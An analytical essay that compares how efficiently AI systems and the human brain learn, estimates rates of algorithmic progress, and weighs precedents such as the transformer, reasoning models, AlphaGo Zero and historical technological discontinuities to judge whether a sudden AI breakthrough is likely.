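Driving is harder to explain. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience. One reason may be that the network has to fit inside the car, and smaller networks need more data to reach the same performance. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each, whereas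 the brain has around 150 trillion synapses.

Byrnes thinks that existing AI systems lack something even when they have as much experience as a human. He argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could train on virtual worlds, videos and books for the equivalent of 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, somebody would have built a self-driving car that way, since it would have been much easier than what the companies did. This is a fair point about existing systems, but it doesn't settle whether they lack an algorithm or only size, because nobody has tried this with a network as large as the brain.

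The fairest comparison may be between an educated adult and a pre-trained model when both are learning something new. Patel notes that adding each skill to a model takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading rules. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt every task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. But a trained model can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the instructions once. Its weights don't change when it does this, so it loses what it learned once the instructions are no longer in its context, and much of the remaining gap is therefore in learning that lasts.

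Networks also do well in some narrow comparisons. Gwern's essay argues that they learn from small amounts of data roughly as well as people or animals do, citing experiments in which researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a transformer's. If that is right, the million-fold figure partly reflects how developers chose to train models, since text was abundant and they had little reason to get the most out of each page.

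### Using more compute to save data

Larger models generally learn more from each example, and the brain is larger than any current model if one synapse counts as one weight. The largest models have around 5 to 10 trillion weights, according to unofficial estimates. Patel argues that size can't explain most of the human advantage, because even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

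This follows from the scaling law that Ho and colleagues started from, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, in which N is the number of weights and D the amount of data. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute between the two in the best way, the terms satisfy

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If N becomes infinite, the term A/N^α disappears. The model can then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, and the saving is

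D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving is about 8.5-fold with the exponents from the Chinchilla study (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), and 7-fold with corrected exponents from a later analysis (about 0.35 and 0.37). Either way, size accounts for only a small part of a 50,000-fold gap.

This calculation may not hold for a very large network trained on very little data, because researchers fitted the curve to models of ordinary size, trained with settings meant to save compute. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training networks of several trillion weights on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, with unusually large adjustments at each step. The essay predicts that such a network would perform poorly until late in training and then generalise much as people do. If so, it would look like a failure until shortly before it succeeded, so a jump could surprise developers. But the proposal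 is speculative, and testing it would take the resources of a large company.

Another approach is for a system to learn a model of its environment from a little real experience, then train on situations that the model generates. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, uses a learned model to plan ahead and to get more out of earlier experience. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was above the human baseline, but it beat that baseline on only 15 of the games and did very badly on some that require long exploration. In *Private Eye*, it scored about 100, against a human score of around 70,000.

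Byrnes doesn't think these methods make AI more like the brain. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and that number would still matter to him if nearly all of the games had taken place inside the system. When people replay a memory or think through a chess game, they usually aren't paying attention to anything else, so imagined practice also takes up part of their lifetime.

Some opponents of Byrnes's view conclude that closing the data gap will probably take more compute than frontier training uses now. They doubt that anyone could train a human-level system with even 1,000 times the compute of the best gaming GPU. The methods just described support their view, since extra weights and imagined experience both require more compute. But Byrnes says he expects training to need little compute mainly because of estimates of how much the brain computes, rather than because of sample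 efficiency. These experiments don't test those estimates.

### How long the gap would take to close

If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, the time needed to close a gap is

years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly factor)

| Yearly factor | Where the rate comes from | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | Million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Byrnes's estimate for the core learning algorithm since the transformer | 18 years | 26 years | 53 years |
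| 2.2 | Gundlach and colleagues' original total for 2012 to 2023 | 5.8 years | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate for pre-training, rounded up | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 13 years |
| 10 | Anson Ho's guess for all training, including data and post-training | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |

The second rate is the eleventh root of 6,930. With Gundlach and colleagues' revised total of 3,360, the rate falls to 2.1, and closing a 1,000-fold gap takes about half a year longer.

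An error in the rate of progress changes these time estimates more than an error in the size of the gap. Increasing the gap from 1,000-fold to a million-fold doubles the time, whereas closing a given gap takes almost nine times as long at the slowest rate in the table as at the fastest. Automated research could also raise the rates.

At the faster estimated rates, gradual progress could reach the brain's efficiency within a decade, and a 1,000-fold jump would bring that forward by three to six years. At Byrnes's slower rate, the same jump would save 26 years, so a jump matters more if the core algorithm is improving slowly.

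### Whether the trend leads towards the brain

All the rates in the table measure how fast compute requirements fall for a given score. Applying them to a gap in data assumes that sample efficiency improves just as fast. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by data, so a threefold yearly gain shared equally between the two would improve data efficiency by a factor of only about 1.7 a year (the square root of 3). At that rate, a 1,000-fold data gap would take almost 13 years to close, and a million-fold gap would take about 25.

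Even 1.7 may be too high, because part of the gain comes from better data and from distillation, which improve the material a model learns from without making it learn more efficiently. Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years. His evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't copy its training methods that way, so he infers that most of the progress comes from data. The inference is plausible but indirect, since competitors also learn methods from published papers.

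If Patel is right, the published trends could continue for years without bringing AI much closer to learning the way people do. The 1.3-fold rate would then be the most relevant, although it too measures savings in compute.

OpenAI's models improved at prediction much faster in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published their pre-training losses, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models on a fixed set of code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better code data or a better algorithm could each have caused this, so the acceleration alone doesn't show that models learn more from the same data. Radar Digital reports that progress on measures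 of capability did not speed up as much.

Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, as Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index.

Anthropic's compute figures are stronger evidence of rapid software progress. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2023, yet they are much more capable. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan attributes this to fast algorithmic progress. Distillation may also have contributed. Nesov suggests that Anthropic could have trained one of the Opus models partly on the output of its larger model, Mythos 5, and the Opus model's compute figure would not include the compute used for Mythos 5.

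Experiments that hold the data fixed give a more direct answer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. This is also Patel's estimate of how much a person hears and reads by adulthood. The study trained larger models with repeated passes over the text, using regularisation to discourage them from memorising it. It also used ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. The researchers extrapolated the measured curves to an ensemble with an unlimited number of models and estimated a loss of 3.34. The estimate fell to 3.17 when they also extrapolated to models of unlimited size.

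These are old techniques from a time when researchers had little data, so the study's success with them suggests that developers had left easy gains unused. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a larger gain, a tenfold improvement in data efficiency after only a few weeks of work. Q Labs trained an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion weights each, 18 billion in total, on 100 million tokens. The ensemble matched what a standard model would need a billion tokens to achieve.

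A tenfold gain in weeks is far faster than any rate in the table, but one would expect that from the first serious effort on a neglected problem. It would reduce a 50,000-fold data gap to 5,000-fold if it held for the far larger datasets of frontier models, which nobody has shown. To use nine tenths less data, the ensemble also needs at least 36 times as much compute as a standard model. A single pass over the text takes about 10^19 FLOP for the whole ensemble, while a standard model sized for a billion tokens by Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per weight would need only 3 × 10^17.

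Other recent methods get more from a fixed collection of text by adding artificial data. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then added its output to the training data. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more original text would have given. Finding related documents and writing new ones took extra compute. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules. The models then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, which reduced both the data and the compute needed.

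If 10^24 FLOP is about right for a human lifetime, the brain is more efficient than frontier models in both compute and data. Most of these experiments improve data efficiency but worsen compute efficiency, and the one that improves both does so by less than a factor of two, so none of them is a precedent for a discovery that improves both a hundredfold. But they also give little support to the idea that steady progress along the present trend will produce a learner as efficient as the brain, even if it produces AI more capable than people.

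## How large AI innovations arrived and spread

No one has yet made the kind of discovery Byrnes expects, so the closest precedents are earlier large AI innovations. Three are fairly well documented: the transformer, reasoning training, and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. They differ in how large and sudden the gain was, how long developers took to use the method at full scale, and how soon their rivals had it.

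### The transformer

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. The improvement was clear but not overwhelming. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) reports a score of 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems. For English to French, the transformer beat every earlier single model with less than a quarter of the computation used to train the previous leader.

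Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the transformer could match older translation systems with 61 times less compute than Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, and 9 times less than GNMT, which Google built in 2016. The 61-fold gain is close to the 77-fold advantage over a plain LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. But developers in 2017 were choosing between the transformer and systems like GNMT, so the gain they saw was about ninefold. In image classification, where Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, a ninefold gain took a little over four years.

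Google published the method, so anyone could use it. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander points out that most of the five years between the paper and the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 went into scaling up. The large English-to-German model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. A year later, training OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 10^20 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 in 2020, and GPT-4 took over 200,000 times as much as GPT-1. Developers also needed other inventions, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which turned text predictors into usable chatbots.

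The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so much of its benefit arrived gradually as companies bought more hardware, and competitors could watch it happen. An equally important method discovered today could skip most of that delay because the hardware already exists.

### Reasoning training

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the problems on that year's AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, while the full version of o1 solved 74%. The score rose from 51% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, but only from 88% to 91% on MMLU. On some language tasks, human judges did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's.

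In August 2025, Epoch AI converted such improvements into a compute-equivalent gain. It fitted an S-shaped curve, f, that predicts a benchmark score from the pre-training compute of OpenAI's ordinary models. Inverting the curve shows how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the reasoning model:

gain = f⁻¹(score of the reasoning model) / training compute of the ordinary model

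The gain from GPT-4o to o1 on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Estimates for other benchmarks and pairs of models were also around 10, although those for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. Scores improved a great deal in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but barely improved in writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken.

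Part of the gain comes from using more compute for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as many tokens when its extended thinking is on. Epoch AI compared its scores with and without extended thinking and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, training alone provides a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10. This assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which is plausible but uncertain. It is similarly uncertain whether o1 started from GPT-4o.

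Another weakness probably makes the estimate too low. OpenAI's later ordinary models had better algorithms as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute and so understates the gain from reasoning.

A tenfold gain equals about two years of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or one year if it grows tenfold, as Anson Ho estimates. Reasoning training is therefore a large step for language models, but small compared with the 400-fold gain in Greenblatt's example.

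Reasoning models also arrived less suddenly inside OpenAI than they seemed to from outside, where the public saw only the finished products. The company had reportedly worked on them since 2023, and o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that the earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's charts already solved about 25% of AIME problems, with roughly 10,000 times less reasoning compute than the later model o3. Byrnes predicts that a brain-like method would also seem more sudden to the public than to its developers, with a far larger gain.

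OpenAI then scaled the method up quickly. o3 came out four months after the full version of o1 and used ten times as much reasoning compute. There was plenty of room for such increases because reasoning training was still a small part of total training compute. Reasoning training for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That was a fifth of the compute used to pre-train the underlying model, and the largest training runs at the time exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI expected tenfold increases every few months to bring reasoning training to the scale of the largest runs within about a year. After that, reasoning compute could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

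This suggests how a new method might produce a burst of progress, followed by a return to a slower trend. By August 2025, OpenAI had changed its priorities and trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the reduction to a focus on post-training a smaller model.

Other developers followed within months:

| Date | Developer | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
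| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview |
| November 2024 | Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview |
| December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| April 2025 | Nvidia | Llama-Nemotron Ultra |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | Phi-4-reasoning |
| June 2025 | Mistral | Magistral |

OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted this as an attempt to stop rivals from training on the reasoning. But DeepSeek's R1 achieved similar benchmark scores only four months after o1-preview, and DeepSeek published its training method. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, trained the model further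 on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

Once one company had a reasoning model, others could train their own models on its output. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron partly on data from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini. Microsoft then did reinforcement learning with less than 0.01% of the compute used for pre-training.

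### AlphaGo Zero

Go programs had been improving through the range of human skill for many years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Both versions first learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by playing against themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and played random moves at first. In each position, it used a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. DeepMind trained the network to predict the game's winner and the moves that the search selected, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

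In the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. Between hours 15 and 40 of a single training run, AlphaGo Zero rose from about 2,400 Elo, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000. The best human player, Ke Jie, was rated about 3,700, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while the older version used 48.

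This run fits Byrnes's comparison of brain-like AI to the self-taught Go programs. DeepMind only needed to leave the program running, without further research, for it to go from skilled to superhuman play.

Greenblatt looks at compute instead. AlphaGo Zero took 25 hours to go from 2,400 to 4,000 Elo, longer than all its earlier training, and this multiplied the total compute used by about 2.7. Greenblatt estimates that this kind of system gains 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a program would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled amateur to far beyond the best professional. He gives a range because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. For example, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

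For AI in general, Greenblatt expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top experts. If that rate held over the whole distance of 5.5 standard deviations in his example, AI would need nearly 40,000 times more compute to cover it. The Go case therefore supports Byrnes's view that little research was left and Greenblatt's view that much more compute was needed. Better algorithms would have to make up for any of that compute that nobody could buy.

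The run also looks less like a jump when one includes the versions that came before it. Silver and colleagues rated them all at five seconds per move:

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Used human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | October 2017 | 5,185 | No |

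AlphaGo's Elo rating rose by about 115 points a month both from Fan to Lee and from Lee to Master, though the versions ran on different hardware. Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games, and its rating was 77% of the way from Lee's to Zero's. DeepMind therefore combined its new method with imitation before showing that the method worked alone. Greenblatt expects developers to do the same with a brain-like learner. Several separate improvements also contributed to the gains, including two changes to the network's design that each added about 600 points.

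Byrnes can point out that imitating human players helped only at first. A network trained on human games started out stronger than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master, an earlier version of AlphaGo, by 89 games to 11.

The largest step in Go may have come earlier, and nobody has measured it. Hernandez and Brown note that efficiency studies only compare systems that can all do the task. They suggest that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken at least 1,000 times more compute. Studies may therefore miss some of the largest gains, because the older method never performed well enough to be compared.

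### Do new methods take over where old ones stall?

Alexander wrote his essay in reply to people who think human-level AI must be far away because it will need a method as new as the transformer. Even if it does, he argues, the wait may be short. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a*. In a common mathematical form, the chance that it ends within *t* more years is

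P(t) = t / (a + t)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For a change as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The rule uses only the date of the last such advance, so these numbers are very rough. Alexander expects the wait to be shorter because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly.

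He also argues that a new method doesn't have to disrupt the trend. As long as language models improve with scale, the leading laboratories don't need an alternative and won't risk much on one. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few confused months trying known proposals until one works. Progress will then continue from where it stopped, at about the same rate. In that case, extrapolating from language models would be the best way to forecast progress, whether or not they lead all the way to human-level AI.

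Reasoning training supports part of this argument. Developers added it to existing models, so progress continued from the level those models had reached, without a drop or a large jump. But developers did not wait for the old approach to stall. OpenAI reportedly began working on reasoning in the year it released GPT-4, and it released o1-preview five months before GPT-4.5, its last large model without a chain of thought. Progress may also have sped up. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, though their statistical test was weak.

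The transformer likewise replaced LSTMs while they were still improving. It started only moderately ahead, as Alexander's argument predicts, and then improved far more with additional compute than LSTMs would have.

Go fits the argument for gradual progress worst. For decades, no program had come close to beating the strongest players. Then, within 15 months of AlphaGo's first win over a professional, DeepMind had a program that beat them 60 games to 0. But few companies had a reason to spend heavily on Go, and Christiano expects smooth progress where many well-funded competitors are trying to improve the same thing. The jump in Go is therefore weaker evidence about language models than about neglected research.

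Alexander's argument also depends on an assumption that could lead to the opposite conclusion. If leading laboratories neglect the alternatives while language models keep improving, one of those alternatives could become much better than language models before anybody tries it at scale. Alexander expects that any leading laboratory willing to bet on a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train networks as large as the human brain. Progress will stay smooth only if somebody invests in the alternatives early, and OpenAI's early investment in reasoning training is an encouraging precedent.

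### How quickly methods spread

A laboratory's lead after a discovery depends on how soon others can reproduce it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared knowledge from private advantages. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each score to the model's training compute, release period and developer.

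Improvements shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. Almost all of this gain came between the first and middle periods, and none between the middle and last, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate later gain. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft needed about 61 times less compute than a typical small developer for the same score, while DeepSeek needed only 2.3 times less. Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

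Their results are less clear about secret algorithms. The study counts better data and the use of stronger models as teachers as part of a developer's advantage. Microsoft, for example, relied heavily on synthetic text for its small Phi models. Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. For OpenAI, the estimate implies roughly a tenfold advantage, but the standard error is almost as large as the estimate. Outsiders also had to guess the size of many proprietary models. The study excludes reasoning models, which are the best-documented case of rapid copying.

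Model capabilities spread faster than these figures suggest. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year. The findings are compatible because distillation copies a model's capabilities but not its training methods.

DeepSeek followed OpenAI after four months, soon enough that the tenfold gain did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. After a gain of several hundredfold, four months might be enough for the leader to get far ahead, particularly if Byrnes is right about how little research would remain. DeepSeek and others also had help that they might not get again. OpenAI had shown publicly that the method worked and that more reinforcement learning gave better results. Its rivals already had ordinary models of similar quality to apply the method to, and they could study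 o1's answers. If a team kept a brain-like learner secret, nobody else would know there was anything to copy.

### New laboratories outside the mainstream

Byrnes expects the crucial work to need little outside money and attract little attention, but investors have recently put a lot of money into research of roughly this kind. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco company founded in late 2025 to train models with less data and compute. The company raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, without having a product. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion in March for AMI Labs, which is developing "world models" that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. He considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

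The startup Flourish, which studies real neurons to build more efficient AI, raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). In June 2026 UKRI, Britain's public research funder, announced £60 million for two laboratories, one of which will look for ways to let AI learn without vast centralised computing.

This makes it less likely that a promising method would go unnoticed until it overtook language models. Nvidia and Alphabet's venture arm have both invested in Flapping Airplanes, and Alphabet's venture arm has also backed Flourish, so large companies already have some connection to this research. Flapping Airplanes also plans to sell its technology to other AI companies, which would bring its improvements into mainstream models. Some of those improvements may be ordinary. Asher Spector, a co-founder,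 told Bloomberg that getting even 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable.

The same funding means that a company outside the leading laboratories could be the first to use a discovery at scale. Epoch AI estimates that the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million. At that price, $1 billion would buy 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 human lifetimes of compute. A start-up that found a method 50 times less efficient than the brain could train a system to adult competence for about $100 million. If it planned to earn its income by selling the method, it would also have less reason than DeepSeek to publish it.

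## Surveys of sudden jumps in other technologies and algorithms

The case for a sudden jump in AI would be stronger if jumps of that size were common elsewhere. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked for such jumps in the history of technology, and other researchers have measured how unevenly algorithms improve.

### How AI Impacts counted jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected stories of sudden progress from the researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, then looked for numerical records to test each one. For the cotton gin, for example, it used the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs.

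They measured a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800:

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

The invention brought 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if the researchers judge that the jump clearly departs from the earlier trend.

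Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Some of the earlier trends were too short or noisy to extrapolate, so only 12 trends (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust. All of these jumps came from ten events, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

The researchers treat 32% as roughly an upper bound because they deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The figure also covers each trend's recorded history, which in a few cases runs to thousands of years. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, but such jumps account for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

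### Nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic flight

Over roughly a thousand years, the best chemical explosives went from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The 1945 Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful per kilogram as TNT, another 11 doublings. At the old rate, those would have taken about 5,500 years. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

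Physics explains much of the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, points out that nuclear sources typically hold about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with a wide gap between the two. A weak first version was also hard to build, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass to start. One reader objected that engineers later made nuclear weapons with very small yields, such as the Davy Crockett, at 10 tons of TNT. But even that weapon was far more powerful per kilogram than any chemical explosive.

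Nuclear weapons brought no sudden jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that the first nuclear bombs cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 including the development programme, while TNT cost roughly $10,000 a ton. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano reaches a similar view of wartime costs and estimates that by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing. Compute efficiency is also a measure of output per unit of cost, and on that kind of measure nuclear weapons took about five years to produce a tenfold gain.

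The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a sudden jump in crossing speed. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in around 16 hours, about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean.

Aeroplanes themselves had improved gradually. The Wright brothers' first machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross the Atlantic. But no aeroplane had the range until 1919, so 16 years of gains in speed affected the Atlantic record all at once.

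Byrnes's brain-like method could overtake language models in the same way. But anyone who followed aviation could have seen the jump coming. Grace similarly argues that a forecaster could have predicted the arrival of intercontinental missiles from the rising speed of rockets.

Alcock and Brown's flight also barely succeeded, ending in a crash landing in Ireland. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022) describes such marginal first successes as typical. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks, and the first steamship to cross the ocean was slower than a fast sailing ship. Later versions usually improved quickly. Korzekwa did not test these patterns rigorously, and estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of the essay's four claims is mostly wrong.

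The pattern supports Greenblatt's expectation that a weak version of any new method will come first. Korzekwa's clearest exception is the nuclear bomb. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. A well-funded and secretive AI project might likewise skip the weak version, or at least keep it secret.

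### How unevenly algorithms improve

The history of computer algorithms is a closer comparison, since gains in AI efficiency often come from better algorithms. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families. Each family contains the successive methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. The study counted a new method as an improvement only if it changed how the number of operations grows with the size of the problem.

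One family of algorithms finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the obvious method took about n³ operations for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and by 1982 to n. For a list of a million numbers, the number of operations fell by a factor of a trillion in five years, and nobody has reduced the growth rate since.

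Just under half the families showed little or no improvement, even for large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, generally because a new method made a practically impossible calculation feasible. How the rest compare with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
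|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 18% | 6% |
| A million | 30% | 15% |
| A billion | 43% | 28% |

Many of these gains depend on scale, as the transformer's do. Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as large but infrequent, averaging only 1.44 per family after the first algorithm, whereas hardware improved smoothly.

This favours Byrnes, but Sherry and Thompson's method of counting makes progress look more uneven than it was. They excluded changes that only make an algorithm a fixed number of times faster, although many useful gains are of this kind. They also excluded approximate methods, such as training a neural network. Theoretical gains also don't always help in practice. In matrix multiplication, where AI produced a major theoretical advance in 2026, some of the fastest algorithms on paper had so much fixed overhead that nobody seems to have used them. But this problem appears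 to be unusual, because Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps for 65% of the families and found almost the same improvements.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found smoother progress in practical performance across logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year over three decades. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades.

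Much of this smoothness comes from averaging. In competitions between programs that solve logic problems, performance rose by 5% to 15% a year, but some problems took almost as long as they had two years earlier, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. A frontier model's efficiency is also an average over many tasks and components, so it should rise fairly smoothly unless a single component matters as much as the transformer did.

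Grace warns that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly, which particularly affects the examples from physics and optimisation. Steady progress also doesn't rule out a later jump. AlphaGo jumped past the best players less than four years after Grace described steady progress in Go.

In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Hanson suggests that algorithms may keep pace with hardware because researchers always have plenty of good ideas, most of which they can't explore until computers are fast enough. This explanation fits language models, which need large experiments. It fits Byrnes's method poorly, because he thinks a gaming GPU would be enough to train it. If he is right, a lack of hardware hasn't delayed the discovery, and steady growth in hardware is no reason to expect gradual progress towards it.

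### What the base rate can show

A base rate is the share of comparable cases in which something happened. The 32% from AI Impacts is a poor base rate for AI, because a jump measured in years looks larger when the earlier trend was slow:

| Event | Measure | Approximate gain | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | 2,000-fold | about 7,000 |
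| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 35-fold | about 500 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship | Ship size | 5-fold | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 4-fold | 351 |
| A new ceramic superconductor in 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 3-fold | 140 |

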